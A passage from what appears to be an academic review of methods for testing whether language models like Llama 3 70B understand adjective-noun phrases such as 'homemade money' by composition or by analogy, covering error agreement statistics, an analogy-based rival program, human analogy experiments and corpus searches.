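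Even identical mistakes can have different causes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied errors on puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one into the other, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model made small changes to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept every altered program that produced exactly that answer. They reproduced about half of people's errors, with a median of two different programs for each of those wrong answers. In one case, a program always used green where the correct rule called for the least common colour, and another program also selected different cells. The search covered only programs close to the correct one, so the number of possible rules is probably higher.

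Two systems can also make errors on the same items because those items are hard for almost any system. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and two systems are each right on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated within each half. Then κ is 0 within each half but 0.45 over the whole set. The correlation across two classes of adjective has the same problem.

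Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found this pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Thirteen networks that differed in, for example, architecture and training method had κ values of around 0.7. But all 13 correctly classified the same 48 per cent of the images, and all 13 failed on another 14 per cent. When the researchers removed such images, κ often fell close to 0. Some of that fall was inevitable because they used the networks' answers to choose which images to remove. With only two networks, this method would leave only disagreements. It is therefore better to define the classes beforehand, as in the model study, where the classes are adjective types.

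Ambiguity can have the same effect. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. The models disagreed more with the students and with each other on texts that divided the students. Clarifying one set of vague instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. This suggests that unclear texts and instructions caused much of the disagreement, whatever process each reader used. People and a model might likewise be divided over *fake crowd* just because there are two kinds of fake crowd.

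Ambiguity doesn't always affect people and models alike. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies in which language models mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable relation between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well the models marked it. It attributes this to models having trouble with other things, such as children's spelling. So if people and models find the same items difficult, that is still some evidence of similarity, but researchers have to rule out features of the items that would affect any reader.

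### Different errors from the same strategy

Two systems that share a strategy must make similar errors only if the strategy itself causes the errors. If two people multiply numbers by the same method and each makes a random slip on 20 per cent of problems, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of the problems, and their κ will be 0 although their strategy is identical. A third person who uses the same method without slipping will also have a κ of 0 with each of them.

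Agreement between people also varies widely. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette data, κ for pairs of the ten participants ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, even though they presumably all recognise objects in broadly the same way. A low κ between a model and people is therefore good evidence of different strategies only if the model and people are similarly accurate and people agree much more with each other than with the model. Geirhos and colleagues' results meet the second requirement, with a κ of 0.068 between models and people and 0.331 between people.

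High agreement within a class of items can rule out some explanations. For phrases with *fake*, if a model's ratings vary with the noun in the same way people's do, the model cannot be using a rule that considers only the adjective. But such agreement does not help distinguish analogy from composition, except on phrases like *homemade money*.

### How to report item-level results

The simplest improvement is to publish the divergence for every phrase, or at least a chart of the distribution, separated by adjective type. Readers could then see whether an average of 0.17 comes from many small mismatches or a few complete ones.

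Researchers should also examine the items on which a model does worst. In *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), GPT-4o mini had to spot newly coined words in sentences under several conditions. One word, *velours* ("velvet"), accounted for half of its errors, and without it the differences between the conditions disappeared. A researcher who looked only at the averages might have built a theory to explain differences that depended on one word. Dropping such an item without saying so would be just as misleading, so researchers should report results both with and without it.

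Researchers can use a regression to find out what the items with divergent answers have in common, by estimating how much each of several properties contributes to the divergence. A new version of Ross and colleagues' regression could include properties of the noun, such as whether a thing needs an official issuer to count as an instance of it. A regression can also test whether a match has a trivial cause. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences in each problem were and how predictable the text was to a small language model, and the models' answers still tracked people's.

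Finally, any score needs a comparison with agreement between people, measured in the same way. For the adjective-noun phrases, a researcher could compare each of the 12 raters' answers with those of the other 11, then do the same with a single answer drawn from the model's probabilities. Using the same measure for both also helps avoid overstating a model's success. In Athreya and Malladi's study, the four best models had κ values between 0.54 and 0.59 when compared with the ten observers as a group. Those values are above the average of 0.489 for pairs of observers, but below the 0.616 that the most typical observer scored when compared with the other nine as a group.

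## Building an analogy model as a rival explanation

Knowing which phrases a model gets wrong is most useful when a rival explanation predicts different mistakes. An explanation by analogy that is described only in words makes few firm predictions, because its defenders can pick a convenient comparison after seeing the answer. For the analogy study, Ross and colleagues therefore wrote a program that follows fixed steps to answer only by analogy. They compared its answers about the 798 phrases with people's answers and with those of Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had the best overall divergence in the model study.

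Ross and colleagues had already included a simpler program of this kind in the model study. It passed on 53 per cent of the phrases under the lenient rule, which accepts any rating within one standard deviation of the human mean. Random guessing passed on 46 per cent and Llama on 89 per cent. A language model could easily beat such a weak program even if the model itself used analogy, so the analogy study needed a stronger one.

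### How the program answers a question

The program's memory contains 279 frequent bigrams from the human-ratings study. For each one, it stores the share of people who chose each of the five answers. These shares stand in for what a person has learned about familiar phrases, such as that a counterfeit watch is still a watch. The memory never includes zero-frequency bigrams.

Given a new phrase, the program takes these steps:

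1. It lists the 100 nouns most similar to the noun in the phrase.
2. In one setting, it also picks the adjective most similar to the one in the phrase.
3. It combines these adjectives and nouns into candidate phrases.
4. It discards every candidate that is not in its memory.
5. It keeps up to five of the most similar phrases that remain.
6. It averages their rating distributions and gives the result as its answer.

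The limit of five reflects estimates of how much people can hold in working memory. An automatic search chose the exact number, usually three to five, by testing how well the program predicted each stored phrase's rating without looking it up.

Suppose, with invented ratings, that the program keeps three neighbours for *counterfeit scarf*:

| Phrase | Definitely not | Probably not | Unsure | Probably yes | Definitely yes |
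|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counterfeit watch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| counterfeit purse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| fake watch | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| **Answer for counterfeit scarf** | 0% | 8% | 0% | 33% | 58% |

If 25 per cent of people said "Probably yes" about the scarf and 75 per cent said "Definitely yes", the program's divergence from their answers would be about 0.05, close to the noise floor.

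The program does not compose the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words. It uses the words *counterfeit* and *scarf* only to find similar words, and never works out what a counterfeit scarf would be. It also relies on the ratings of other phrases, which the principle of compositionality rules out, as Szabó (2008) explains in *The Case for Compositionality*.

Researchers can also switch the program's memory on or off for the 279 stored phrases. With memory on, the program answers a question about a stored phrase with that phrase's own ratings. With memory off, it uses the phrase's neighbours instead. The switch makes no difference for zero-frequency phrases.

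### Three measures of similarity

The program needs a way to decide that a scarf is more like a purse than like a rumour. Ross and colleagues tried three.

GloVe represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. The program compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a| |b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

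Another version of the program uses vectors from Llama itself. To get a vector for each word, the researchers gave Llama the word on its own and averaged its last-layer vectors across the word's pieces. If Llama answers by analogy, its own vectors might be a better guide to which phrases it treats as similar.

The last measure avoids learned vectors altogether. WordNet is a hand-made dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of categories, and Wu-Palmer similarity measures how close two nouns are within it:

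similarity = 2 × depth(c)/(depth(a) + depth(b)),

where c is the most specific category that includes both nouns. Suppose, with invented depths, that *scarf* and *glove* are both at depth 8 and share a category at depth 6. Their similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. If *scarf* and another noun at depth 8 share only a category at depth 2, it is 4/16, or 0.25. WordNet has no such hierarchy for adjectives, so this version compares only nouns.

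The choice of measure had little effect on the results. When the program compared only nouns, GloVe and WordNet gave very similar scores, and Llama's vectors did slightly better. The measure is therefore probably not the program's main weakness.

### Equal totals, different generalisation

Here are the average divergences from people for Llama and for a version of the program that uses GloVe, one similar adjective and four neighbours:

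| | Zero-frequency phrases | All phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Analogy program, memory on | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Analogy program, memory off | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With memory on, the program matches Llama overall. But it scores a perfect 0 on the 279 stored phrases, which are 35 per cent of the set, because it returns the same ratings that the researchers compare it with. It averages 0.26 on the other 65 per cent, so its overall average is 0.65 × 0.26, or 0.17. Llama had no access to the ratings and reached the same average by doing about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar phrases.

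Llama therefore generalises much better than the program, even though the two tie overall. On zero-frequency phrases, the program's main versions reached 0.25 at best and one WordNet version reached 0.24, both well short of Llama's 0.17. On the whole set, that WordNet version slightly beat Llama, with 0.16. The argument from human-like answers is about new inputs, so the scores on those inputs matter more than the totals. On those inputs, looking up familiar phrases and using analogy for the rest falls short as an explanation of Llama's answers, although the totals alone might suggest otherwise.

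Perfect recall is also unrealistic, since even a second group of people would diverge from the first by about 0.05. If the program's stored ratings were off by that much, its total would rise from 0.17 to about 0.19.

### Where the program fails

The program does badly when people's answer is unusual for the adjective. Its divergence is 0.81 for *homemade money* and 0.58 for *tiny abundance*. People lean towards no on both, but the answer is yes for all but two of the stored phrases with *homemade* and *tiny*, so averaging them produces a yes.

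A memory of frequent phrases will often lack such exceptions, but a better choice of neighbour could still have led to the right answer. When Ross and colleagues asked people for analogies in a separate experiment, the comparisons for *homemade money* included *counterfeit money*.

Ross and colleagues also tested which of the program's predicted distributions differed significantly from the human ones. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which adds up each distribution's probabilities along the scale and finds the largest gap between the two running totals, and they corrected for the number of phrases tested. Ten predictions differed significantly with memory on, including three for zero-frequency phrases, and 20 differed with memory off.

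These counts are small partly because the test is weak. With 12 ratings per phrase and 798 tests, a rough calculation suggests that the gap has to be about 0.6 to be significant. The program could put half its probability on the wrong end of the scale and still pass. The test therefore provides good evidence that the program is wrong about those 10 or 20 phrases, but almost no evidence that it is right about the others.

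### Does Llama make the same mistakes?

If Llama answered by a similar kind of analogy, it and the analogy program should tend to do badly on the same phrases. Ross and colleagues ran the program with Llama's vectors and used its divergences to predict Llama's. They explained 12 per cent of the variance with memory off and 4 per cent with memory on. The paper's conclusion gives 16 per cent for what appears to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.35, 0.2 and 0.4, so the relation is weak even if 16 per cent is right.

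The drop to 4 per cent is unsurprising, since with memory on, the program's divergence is 0 for a third of the phrases, however hard they are for Llama. The 12 per cent with memory off is the fairer figure. The program's divergences explained 40 per cent of the variance for people the researchers had asked to use analogy, though on a smaller and differently chosen set of phrases. By comparison, 12 per cent looks low for a system that uses analogy.

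But the comparison is indirect, because it correlates the program's divergence from people with Llama's instead of comparing their answers. Suppose everyone is unsure about a phrase, the program answers "Definitely yes" and Llama answers "Definitely not". Both have a divergence of 1 from people, so they count as alike in the regression. The comparison can also miss a real similarity. If Llama uses analogy, it draws on what it has learned about watches and purses, which may differ from the human ratings in the program's memory. Its mistakes would then differ from the program's even if it followed the same steps.

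Separate regressions in the two studies show which kinds of phrase are hard for each system:

| Kind of phrase | Analogy program | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Typically subsective adjective, but people say no | worse | worse |
| Typically privative adjective, but people say yes | worse | slightly better |
| People disagree with one another | better | worse |

The differences may come more from how the systems produce a distribution than from how they interpret a phrase. The program averages several neighbours, which spreads its probability over more answers. This helps when people disagree and hurts when they agree (for example, that a counterfeit watch is a watch). Llama tends to concentrate its probability on one answer, which has the opposite effect.

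Both systems have trouble with exceptions to typically subsective adjectives, which makes it harder to rule out analogy for Llama. Ross and colleagues found that Llama did badly on *homemade bus* as well as *homemade cat*, and that all the models struggled with phrases like *illegal currency*. We might expect Llama's firm yes about the homemade cat if it carried over the answer from other homemade things. A model that composes could make the same mistake if it misrepresented what being a cat requires, but the mistake is hardly evidence for composition.

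### The effect of a small memory

A person knows many thousands of adjective-noun phrases, but the program has only 279, with 89 different nouns. Only one of these phrases contains *knockoff*, and none contains *unimportant*. When the program compares only nouns, it often finds no usable neighbour for these adjectives and returns no answer, which always counts as wrong. This probably helps explain why the version with GloVe and nouns alone did worse on zero-frequency phrases than giving each answer a probability of 20 per cent.

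Ross and colleagues also tried a more balanced memory of the 23 most frequent phrases for each adjective, or 276 in all. The best score on zero-frequency phrases improved only from 0.26 to 0.25. But this memory was no larger than the original, so the result does not show how the program would do with as many phrases to choose from as a person has.

They tested a larger memory by adding 340 phrases that people had suggested as analogies in the separate experiment. These brought in 260 nouns and 91 adjectives, far more than the 12 adjectives in the original data. The effect depended on the measure:

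| Original memory of 279 phrases, then with 340 added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, all phrases, memory off | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Divergence, zero-frequency phrases | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Lenient score, all phrases, memory off | 69% | 74% |
| Lenient score, zero-frequency phrases | 77% | 76% |

The divergence got much worse because most of the new phrases came with a single rating. The program treats one person's "Definitely yes" as a distribution with all the probability on that answer. If people are spread evenly over the five answers, the divergence of such a distribution is 0.61. With the balanced memory, the new phrases hardly changed the divergence, while the lenient score on zero-frequency phrases rose from 76 to 79 per cent.

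The improvement in the lenient score is also somewhat unreliable, because the program received some information about the phrases it was being tested on. Nobody had rated the added phrases themselves. If someone compared a homemade lake to homemade cookies and then rated the lake, the researchers stored that rating under *homemade cookies*, and the program could later use it to answer the question about the lake.

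Still, the results show how much depends on the way researchers build a rival. On zero-frequency phrases, the simple program in the model study had a lenient score of 57 per cent, and the new one scored 77 per cent before any additions. Llama scored 91 per cent. Better construction therefore closed more than half of the gap that had originally suggested that language models do something more sophisticated than analogy. (So did the baseline that ignores the noun.)

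### Why beating one program does not eliminate analogy

In the analogy study, Ross and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models rely entirely on analogy for these phrases, and that both probably use composition. For the language model, this is an argument by elimination: its answers come from analogy or composition, analogy does not explain them, so composition probably does. This argument requires that the list of alternatives be complete and that the researchers have ruled out all but one, and it is not clear that either condition holds here.

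The evidence counts against this program, with its small memory and simple averaging. Another program might give closer neighbours more weight, or look for neighbours that share the property that matters, such as needing an official issuer. People who were asked to use analogy came closer than the program to the original human answers on zero-frequency phrases (0.14 against 0.25). The comparison is not exact, because that experiment used phrases on which people mostly agree, but it suggests that analogy can do better than this program.

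*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) shows how one setting can change the conclusion about a whole family of rival explanations. It re-examines work by Jian and Manning on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class. A simple program that only counted which words occurred with each verb made these distinctions in the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2, unlike the counting program, tends to learn abstract classes first.

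The counting program had a setting, k, that controlled how much each observation changed its probabilities. It started every word's count at k. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and the program counts one word after a verb. With k = 0.01, it gives that word a probability of (1 + 0.01)/(1 + 1,000 × 0.01), or about 9 per cent. With k = 10, the probability is 0.11 per cent, barely above the 0.10 per cent for each of the other words.

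Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated programs that learned about each verb separately, with no information about classes. With a low k, differences between individual verbs appeared first, as in the original counting program. With a high k, the classes appeared to come first, as in GPT-2. The order changed because the two tests used different criteria. The researchers counted individual differences as detected once the divergence between verbs of the same class passed a fixed threshold, and a high k keeps all divergences small for longer. They counted classes as detected once verbs were closer to their own class than to the other, which can be true even when all the divergences are tiny. The original counting program had therefore failed to match GPT-2 at one setting, but other programs that only memorised could match GPT-2's order.

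Nobody has shown that a similar change would bring the adjective-noun program up to Llama's level. Ross and colleagues cannot tell whether the program fails because analogy is unsuitable for some phrases or because its memory is too small. They think more data with full rating distributions might improve it significantly, but they leave open how much data would be realistic for a person. They also accept that the program defines similarity more narrowly than people do.

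Ruling out pure analogy would not establish full composition, because a model could also use a usual answer for each adjective with a few learned exceptions, or a mixture of analogy and composition. Ross and colleagues accept such a mixture for people, who they think quite possibly do not compose in every case. They write that their results do not prove genuine composition in Llama but provide "exciting indications that it might" be happening. They think Llama at least takes better account of how the adjective and the noun interact than their program does. The scores on zero-frequency phrases support that weaker claim much better than they support composition. In the abstract of her dissertation, Ross states more firmly that analogical generalisation does not explain success on the task.

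Analogy also remains a plausible explanation for language models' behaviour in other tasks. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports how people and models extend the invented verb *blorked* to new sentences. The models generalised fully only when they could draw an analogy in meaning with an existing verb. When such an analogy was impossible or very difficult, they did worse on passive sentences than on active ones.

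### How to build a fair rival

An analogy model is a fair rival only if it has information comparable to the language model's. In the analogy study, the program had ratings from the same experiment it was predicting, while Llama had learned from vastly more text. To test whether Llama uses analogy, researchers could ask it about several thousand frequent phrases and store its answers in the program. The program would then predict how Llama would answer about a new phrase if Llama used analogy, and the researchers could compare that prediction with Llama's actual answer.

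Researchers should also put as much effort into improving the analogy model as they would if it were their preferred explanation. They should vary the similarity measure, the number and weighting of neighbours and the size of the memory, and report the best version. They need to choose these settings on phrases outside the final test, or the analogy model gains an unfair advantage. Ross and colleagues chose the number of neighbours this way, but they used frequent phrases, and the best number for those may not be the best for rare ones. A separate set of rare phrases would be better for tuning.

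Both systems then have to answer the same questions on the same scale. Researchers should report separately any phrases for which the analogy model found no neighbour, because otherwise a gap in its memory looks like a failure of analogy.

Before testing the language model, the researchers should record what each explanation predicts and choose phrases on which the predictions differ, such as *homemade money*. They would need a program that composes meanings as well as one that uses analogy. The analogy study has only the second, so whatever analogy fails to explain is attributed to composition, even though the study has no predictions from composition to check. A program that composes would need a list of the properties each noun requires and a rule for how each adjective changes them. It might do well on *homemade money* and still fail on *fake crowd*, because people picture different things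 when they read it.

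## Testing whether an analogy was available

People can answer by analogy only if they know a similar phrase and its answer. If nobody can think of such a phrase for *fake impression*, analogy is a poor explanation of how people judge it, even if it works well for *counterfeit scarf*. The analogy program could not show whether people can think of one, because its small memory may have lacked comparisons that any adult would think of. So in the second half of the analogy study, Ross and colleagues asked people to come up with the analogies themselves.

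### Asking people for an analogy

The researchers chose 96 of the 798 phrases, spread evenly over the 12 adjectives. Thirty-five were zero-frequency phrases and the rest were frequent. The original raters had largely agreed on each phrase, which makes it easier to see whether analogy changes the answer.

Participants read a question such as "Is a knockoff watch still a watch?" and first said whether they could think of an analogy that would help. If they could, they typed it in one to three words and used it to answer the question. Otherwise, they answered without one. In the instructions' example, someone who wonders whether a toy hippo is still large can think of a toy elephant, which usually isn't. The analogy had to be a phrase whose answer the participant knew without thinking. For two of the three practice questions, including whether a hard-boiled egg is still runny, the recommended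 response was that no helpful analogy came to mind.

Ross and colleagues recruited 176 speakers of American English through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They excluded 33 who did not meet the language criteria, failed attention checks or did not follow the instructions about analogy, which left 143.

Participants reported an analogy in 56.4 per cent of responses. Most of these analogies kept the adjective and changed the noun.

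| What the participant typed | Share of analogies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same adjective, different noun | 58.4% | knockoff watch → knockoff purse |
| Different adjective and noun | 25.4% | false impression → wrong interpretation |
| Different adjective, same noun | 10% | homemade money → counterfeit money |
| A single noun | 6.2% | artificial rumour → lie |

People searched much more widely than the program did. One person, for example, compared a multicolored weapon to painted nails. They also favored well-known examples of the adjective, even when the nouns had little in common. *Knockoff purse* came up 11 times and *counterfeit money* 10 times.

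*Fake impression* was the only phrase for which nobody found an analogy. The original raters still largely agreed about it, so they probably had some other way of answering. This is the experiment's clearest case of no analogy being available, but it is only one phrase.

Half or fewer of the participants found an analogy for 10 of the 35 zero-frequency phrases. Ross and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that analogy can explain how people deal with new phrases. But participants had the same difficulty with 24 per cent of all 96 phrases, which implies about 13 of the 61 frequent ones. That is 29 per cent of the new phrases and about 21 per cent of the familiar ones, which is not a large difference. Phrase frequency also did not significantly predict whether a participant would find an analogy. Analogies seem to be nearly as easy to find for new phrases as for familiar ones, as a defender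 of analogy would hope.

These figures also depend on what people are willing to report. Thirteen of the 143 participants never gave an analogy. If about 12 people saw each phrase, each participant saw about eight, and someone with a 56.4 per cent chance of finding an analogy for each phrase would almost never fail on all eight. People must therefore differ in how easily they find analogies or in what they count as one. Some may also use analogies without noticing. The figures for single phrases are very rough, because with about 12 people per phrase, an availability of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

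### How analogy misleads people about homemade money

Ross and colleagues then measured how far the answers people gave by analogy diverged from the original ratings, for which people could reason however they liked. The average divergence was 0.16 overall, 0.14 for zero-frequency phrases, 0.21 for typically privative adjectives, 0.32 for *fake* and 0.35 for *homemade*.

Some of this is due to chance. The noise floor of 0.04 to 0.05 assumes 12 ratings per phrase, but the answers by analogy averaged only about seven ratings per phrase. Chance divergence is roughly inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so a floor of around 0.07 seems more realistic. The average shift beyond that floor is real but not large.

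The shift was large for *homemade money* and *homemade currency*. The original raters leaned towards no for *homemade money*, but many people who used an analogy said yes. To find an analogy, someone looks for a similar phrase with an obvious answer, and the easiest ones to find are about other homemade things. Homemade cookies are cookies, so homemade money should be money, but this comparison leaves out the need for an official issuer.

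Some participants thought of *counterfeit money* instead. But to see that it is a better guide than cookies, a person has to realise that whether something counts as money depends on who made it. A person who realises this has already mostly combined the meanings of *homemade* and *money*. Similarly, Ross and colleagues point out that a participant may have arrived at *wrong interpretation* as an analogy for *false impression* by first working out what a false impression is and then looking for a phrase that means the same. So some of the available analogies may be products of composition.

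Ross and colleagues conclude that the original raters did not all use analogy, because if they had, they would have given the answers that people give by analogy. This is a reasonable inference for *homemade money*, though asking for an analogy may change which ones people think of. Perhaps the original raters thought of counterfeit money unprompted, while people who had to enter an analogy typed cookies for lack of a better one. To check this, researchers could compare the ratings of participants who chose different analogies for the same phrase. They could also check whether participants who found no analogy for *homemade money* mostly said no, like the original raters. If so, it would be more likely that the analogies caused the shift, rather than some other difference between the two experiments. The paper reports divergences only for the answers that used an analogy.

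The researchers also picked some phrases because they expected analogy to work poorly on them, including *homemade* phrases with nouns that were likely to get a no. The average of 0.16 is therefore not an estimate for all 798 phrases. If each adjective had eight phrases, the average without *homemade* would be about 0.14. A few clear failures are enough to support the claim that analogy fails on some phrases, even when the phrases were chosen to be hard.

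### Few analogies also mean few ratings

Ross and colleagues next tested whether analogies are less reliable when they are harder to find. They used each phrase's analogy availability to predict its divergence with a beta regression, a method for predicting quantities between 0 and 1. Phrases with higher availability had lower divergence (p < 0.001). They interpret this to mean that analogies that are harder to find are more likely to lead people to a different answer.

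Another possible explanation is the number of ratings. Only people who found an analogy contributed to the new distribution, so a phrase for which few people found one also has few ratings, and small samples inflate the measured divergence. Shade and Altmann (2023) derived this bias for word frequencies in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* and found that it depends on the sizes of both samples.

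An example shows how this could affect the regression. Suppose that 25 per cent of people think a phrase deserves "Probably yes" and 75 per cent "Definitely yes", that the original ratings match these shares exactly, and that using an analogy never changes anyone's answer.

| People out of 12 who find an analogy | Availability | Expected divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.09 |
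| 6 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 12 | 100% | 0.02 |

In this example, the divergence falls as availability rises even though analogy has no effect. At least part of the reported link may therefore be an artefact of sample size. The artefact is probably too small to explain the largest shifts, such as the one for *homemade money*, but the regression measures the trend across all the phrases.

Ross and colleagues report no control for the number of analogy ratings, and adding that number to the regression would not solve the problem. If about 12 people saw every phrase, the number of analogy ratings is about 12 times the availability, and a regression cannot separate the effects of two predictors that carry the same information.

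A better analysis would give every phrase the same number of ratings. For example, a researcher could drop the phrases with fewer than four analogy ratings, draw four at random from each of the others, compute the divergence, and average over many draws. If availability still predicted the divergence, unequal sample sizes could not be the reason. But this would exclude the phrases with the fewest analogies, which matter most to the hypothesis.

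Another approach keeps more of the phrases by estimating how much divergence chance alone would produce. For a phrase with three analogy ratings, the researcher would repeatedly draw three ratings from the original distribution and measure how far each draw diverges from it. Subtracting the average of these divergences from the observed divergence estimates the shift due to analogy. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes a related correction, which redraws from both samples. This correction works badly for a phrase with a single analogy rating, because redrawing from one rating always gives the same rating.

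Any new regression should also account for the adjective. The *homemade* phrases had unusually high divergence because of how the researchers chose their nouns. If these phrases also had low availability, they alone could produce much of the trend. The most convincing solution would be to recruit more people until every phrase except *fake impression* had at least 12 analogy ratings.

### Why no single phrase differed significantly

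Ross and colleagues also compared the two distributions for each phrase with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, correcting for the number of phrases. They found no significant difference for any phrase, not even *homemade money*, but point out that with at most 12 ratings per phrase, this does not show that the distributions are the same.

Some phrases could not have passed the test no matter how people answered. With 95 phrases, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.05/95, or 0.0005. Suppose a phrase has 12 original ratings and four by analogy, and all four are higher than any of the 12. There are 1,820 ways to choose which four of the 16 ratings belong to the analogy group, and two of them separate the groups completely (one in each direction). The p-value is then 2/1,820, or about 0.001, which is too high to pass.

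The number of ratings needed also depends on the size of the difference. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, studied how many observations are enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them. For the better of their two methods, a sufficient number is inversely proportional to the divergence. By that rule, a phrase with a divergence of 0.08 needs twice as many ratings as one with 0.16. Ross and colleagues faced a harder problem because they had to estimate both distributions from small samples.

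### Does availability predict where a language model fails?

If Llama 3 70B Instruct relied on the same kind of analogy as people, we might expect its answers to be less human-like on phrases for which people find few analogies. Ross and colleagues tested this using data from the model study on how far the model's answers diverged from people's on each phrase. Analogy availability explained only 5 per cent of the variance in this divergence (p = 0.03), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. The divergence between people's free answers and their answers by analogy also explained 5 per cent (p = 0.04). Ross and colleagues conclude that analogical reasoning is a poor explanation of the model's behaviour.

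This is weak evidence against analogy, because what comes to a person's mind in a few seconds is a poor guide to what a model has stored. Llama learned from far more text than anyone could read. It might have information about dozens of things that people call fake impressions, such as an actor's bad impersonation, even though no participant thought of a comparison. It might also lack answers that people find too obvious to write down. So a model could rely on analogy for every phrase and still be at least as human-like on the phrases that people find difficult as on the others.

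These data would also make a real link between availability and the model's divergence look weaker than it is. The availability figures are rough, and the divergence is based on only about 12 human ratings per phrase. People mostly agree on all 96 phrases, so the test leaves out the divisive phrases on which Llama tends to do worst.

A more direct test would compare Llama's answers with both sets of human answers. For *homemade money*, people's free answers differ greatly from their answers by analogy. If Llama's distribution were much closer to the answers by analogy, that would suggest it makes the same kind of comparison as people who think of cookies. If it were closer to the free answers, Llama would at least not be following the analogies that people find most readily. The 5 per cent figure cannot distinguish these cases because, like the regression on the analogy program, it is not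 based on a comparison of the answers themselves.

### Counting the supporting examples in a training corpus

For a language model, analogy availability corresponds to how much text in its training data supports an answer by analogy. Researchers can measure this if the data are public.

Spiesberger and colleagues developed a suitable method when they searched Olmo 3's training data for near-duplicates of benchmark problems. They turned the problems and the training texts into vectors and ranked the texts by similarity to each problem. For two programming benchmarks, they then took 100 texts per problem from the most similar 0.1 per cent of each training dataset and had a language model judge which ones were near-duplicates.

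The second step was necessary because similar texts are often not near-duplicates. Even within the top 0.1 per cent, almost none of the least similar texts were near-duplicates, compared with 60 to 85 per cent of those with a similarity above 0.8. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5 per cent of the unrelated pairs but missed 30 per cent of one type of near-duplicate for CodeForces problems.

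The results also depended on how many matches the researchers checked. A near-duplicate was the closest match for 28 per cent of the CodeForces problems, but 76 per cent had at least one among their 100 closest matches in each dataset. Measures of whether a person had an analogy available probably have the same weakness, since people might find more analogies if they had longer to think.

To apply this method to adjective-noun phrases, a researcher would search Olmo 3's data for similar phrases, such as *counterfeit watch* for *counterfeit scarf*. The judge would have to decide whether each passage suggests that a counterfeit watch is a watch, suggests that it is not, or leaves the question open. Counting how often the phrases occur would not be enough, because a report that customs officers seized 400 counterfeit watches calls them watches but does not settle whether they are. The researcher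 could then add up the passages on each side, giving more weight to phrases more similar to *counterfeit scarf*.

The choice of weights can change the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 500 passages in which other homemade things count as what the noun names, and 50 in which counterfeit money does not count as money. If each passage of the first kind has a weight of 0.2 and each of the second kind has a weight of 0.9, the totals are 100 for yes and 45 for no, so analogy predicts that homemade money is money. If the first weight is 0.05 instead, the totals are 25 for yes and 45 for no, so analogy predicts that homemade money is not money. The researcher therefore has to fix the weights before looking at the model's answers.

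The next step is to see whether the model's answers follow these totals. Spiesberger and colleagues report that other researchers have done something similar with benchmarks, correlating the number of duplicates of each item with models' accuracy on it. Such a correlation can be misleading because easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a near-duplicate, so a model could do better on problems with near-duplicates because they are easier. For adjective-noun phrases, a fair analysis would have to control for how common each word is and how much people agree about the phrase.

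A model may also fail to use an analogy that its training data make possible. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* includes a test with ten more invented verbs, such as *crined* and *smeshed*. One kind of network, GPT-BERT, succeeded on none of the verbs when trained only to predict the next word, but succeeded on some when also trained to fill in missing words. The researchers suggest that the added training may help models generalise from familiar verbs with similar meanings, at least where the analogy is easiest to draw.

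Even a strong link between supporting examples and human-like answers would not establish that a model uses analogy. A model that composes also has to learn what *counterfeit* means, and could well learn it from passages about counterfeit watches and handbags. More of these passages could therefore improve a model's answer about the scarf under either explanation. Phrases like *homemade money* are again more useful to test, because most of the supporting examples might point to the wrong answer. If the model answered yes more firmly as the number of passages about homemade bread and cookies grew, that would favour analogy. Retraining the model without those passages would show whether they caused the change.

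## Rules or analogy: tests with invented words

For adjective-noun phrases, Ross and colleagues had a program that answers by analogy but none that answers by composition, so they could test only one of the two explanations. Researchers who study word endings have working programs of both kinds, some that apply rules and others that use analogy, and can compare them with people and language models on invented words.

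The psycholinguist Jean Berko introduced this kind of test in 1958 with invented words such as *wug*. Nobody can have memorised the past tense of a verb a researcher has just made up, so people who supply one must be extending what they know about other words. A rule such as "add *-ed*" produces the past tense from the form of the new word alone, while analogy uses the past tenses of similar words. Rules therefore play much the same role here as composition does for *counterfeit scarf*.

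### Many rules for one past tense

In the 1980s, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that people form regular past tenses with a rule, but memorise irregular ones and occasionally extend them by analogy. In *Rules vs. analogy in English past tenses* (2003), the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes proposed instead that people have many rules, some general and some narrow. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, illustrate the proposal with the invented verb *gleed*, to which two rules apply:

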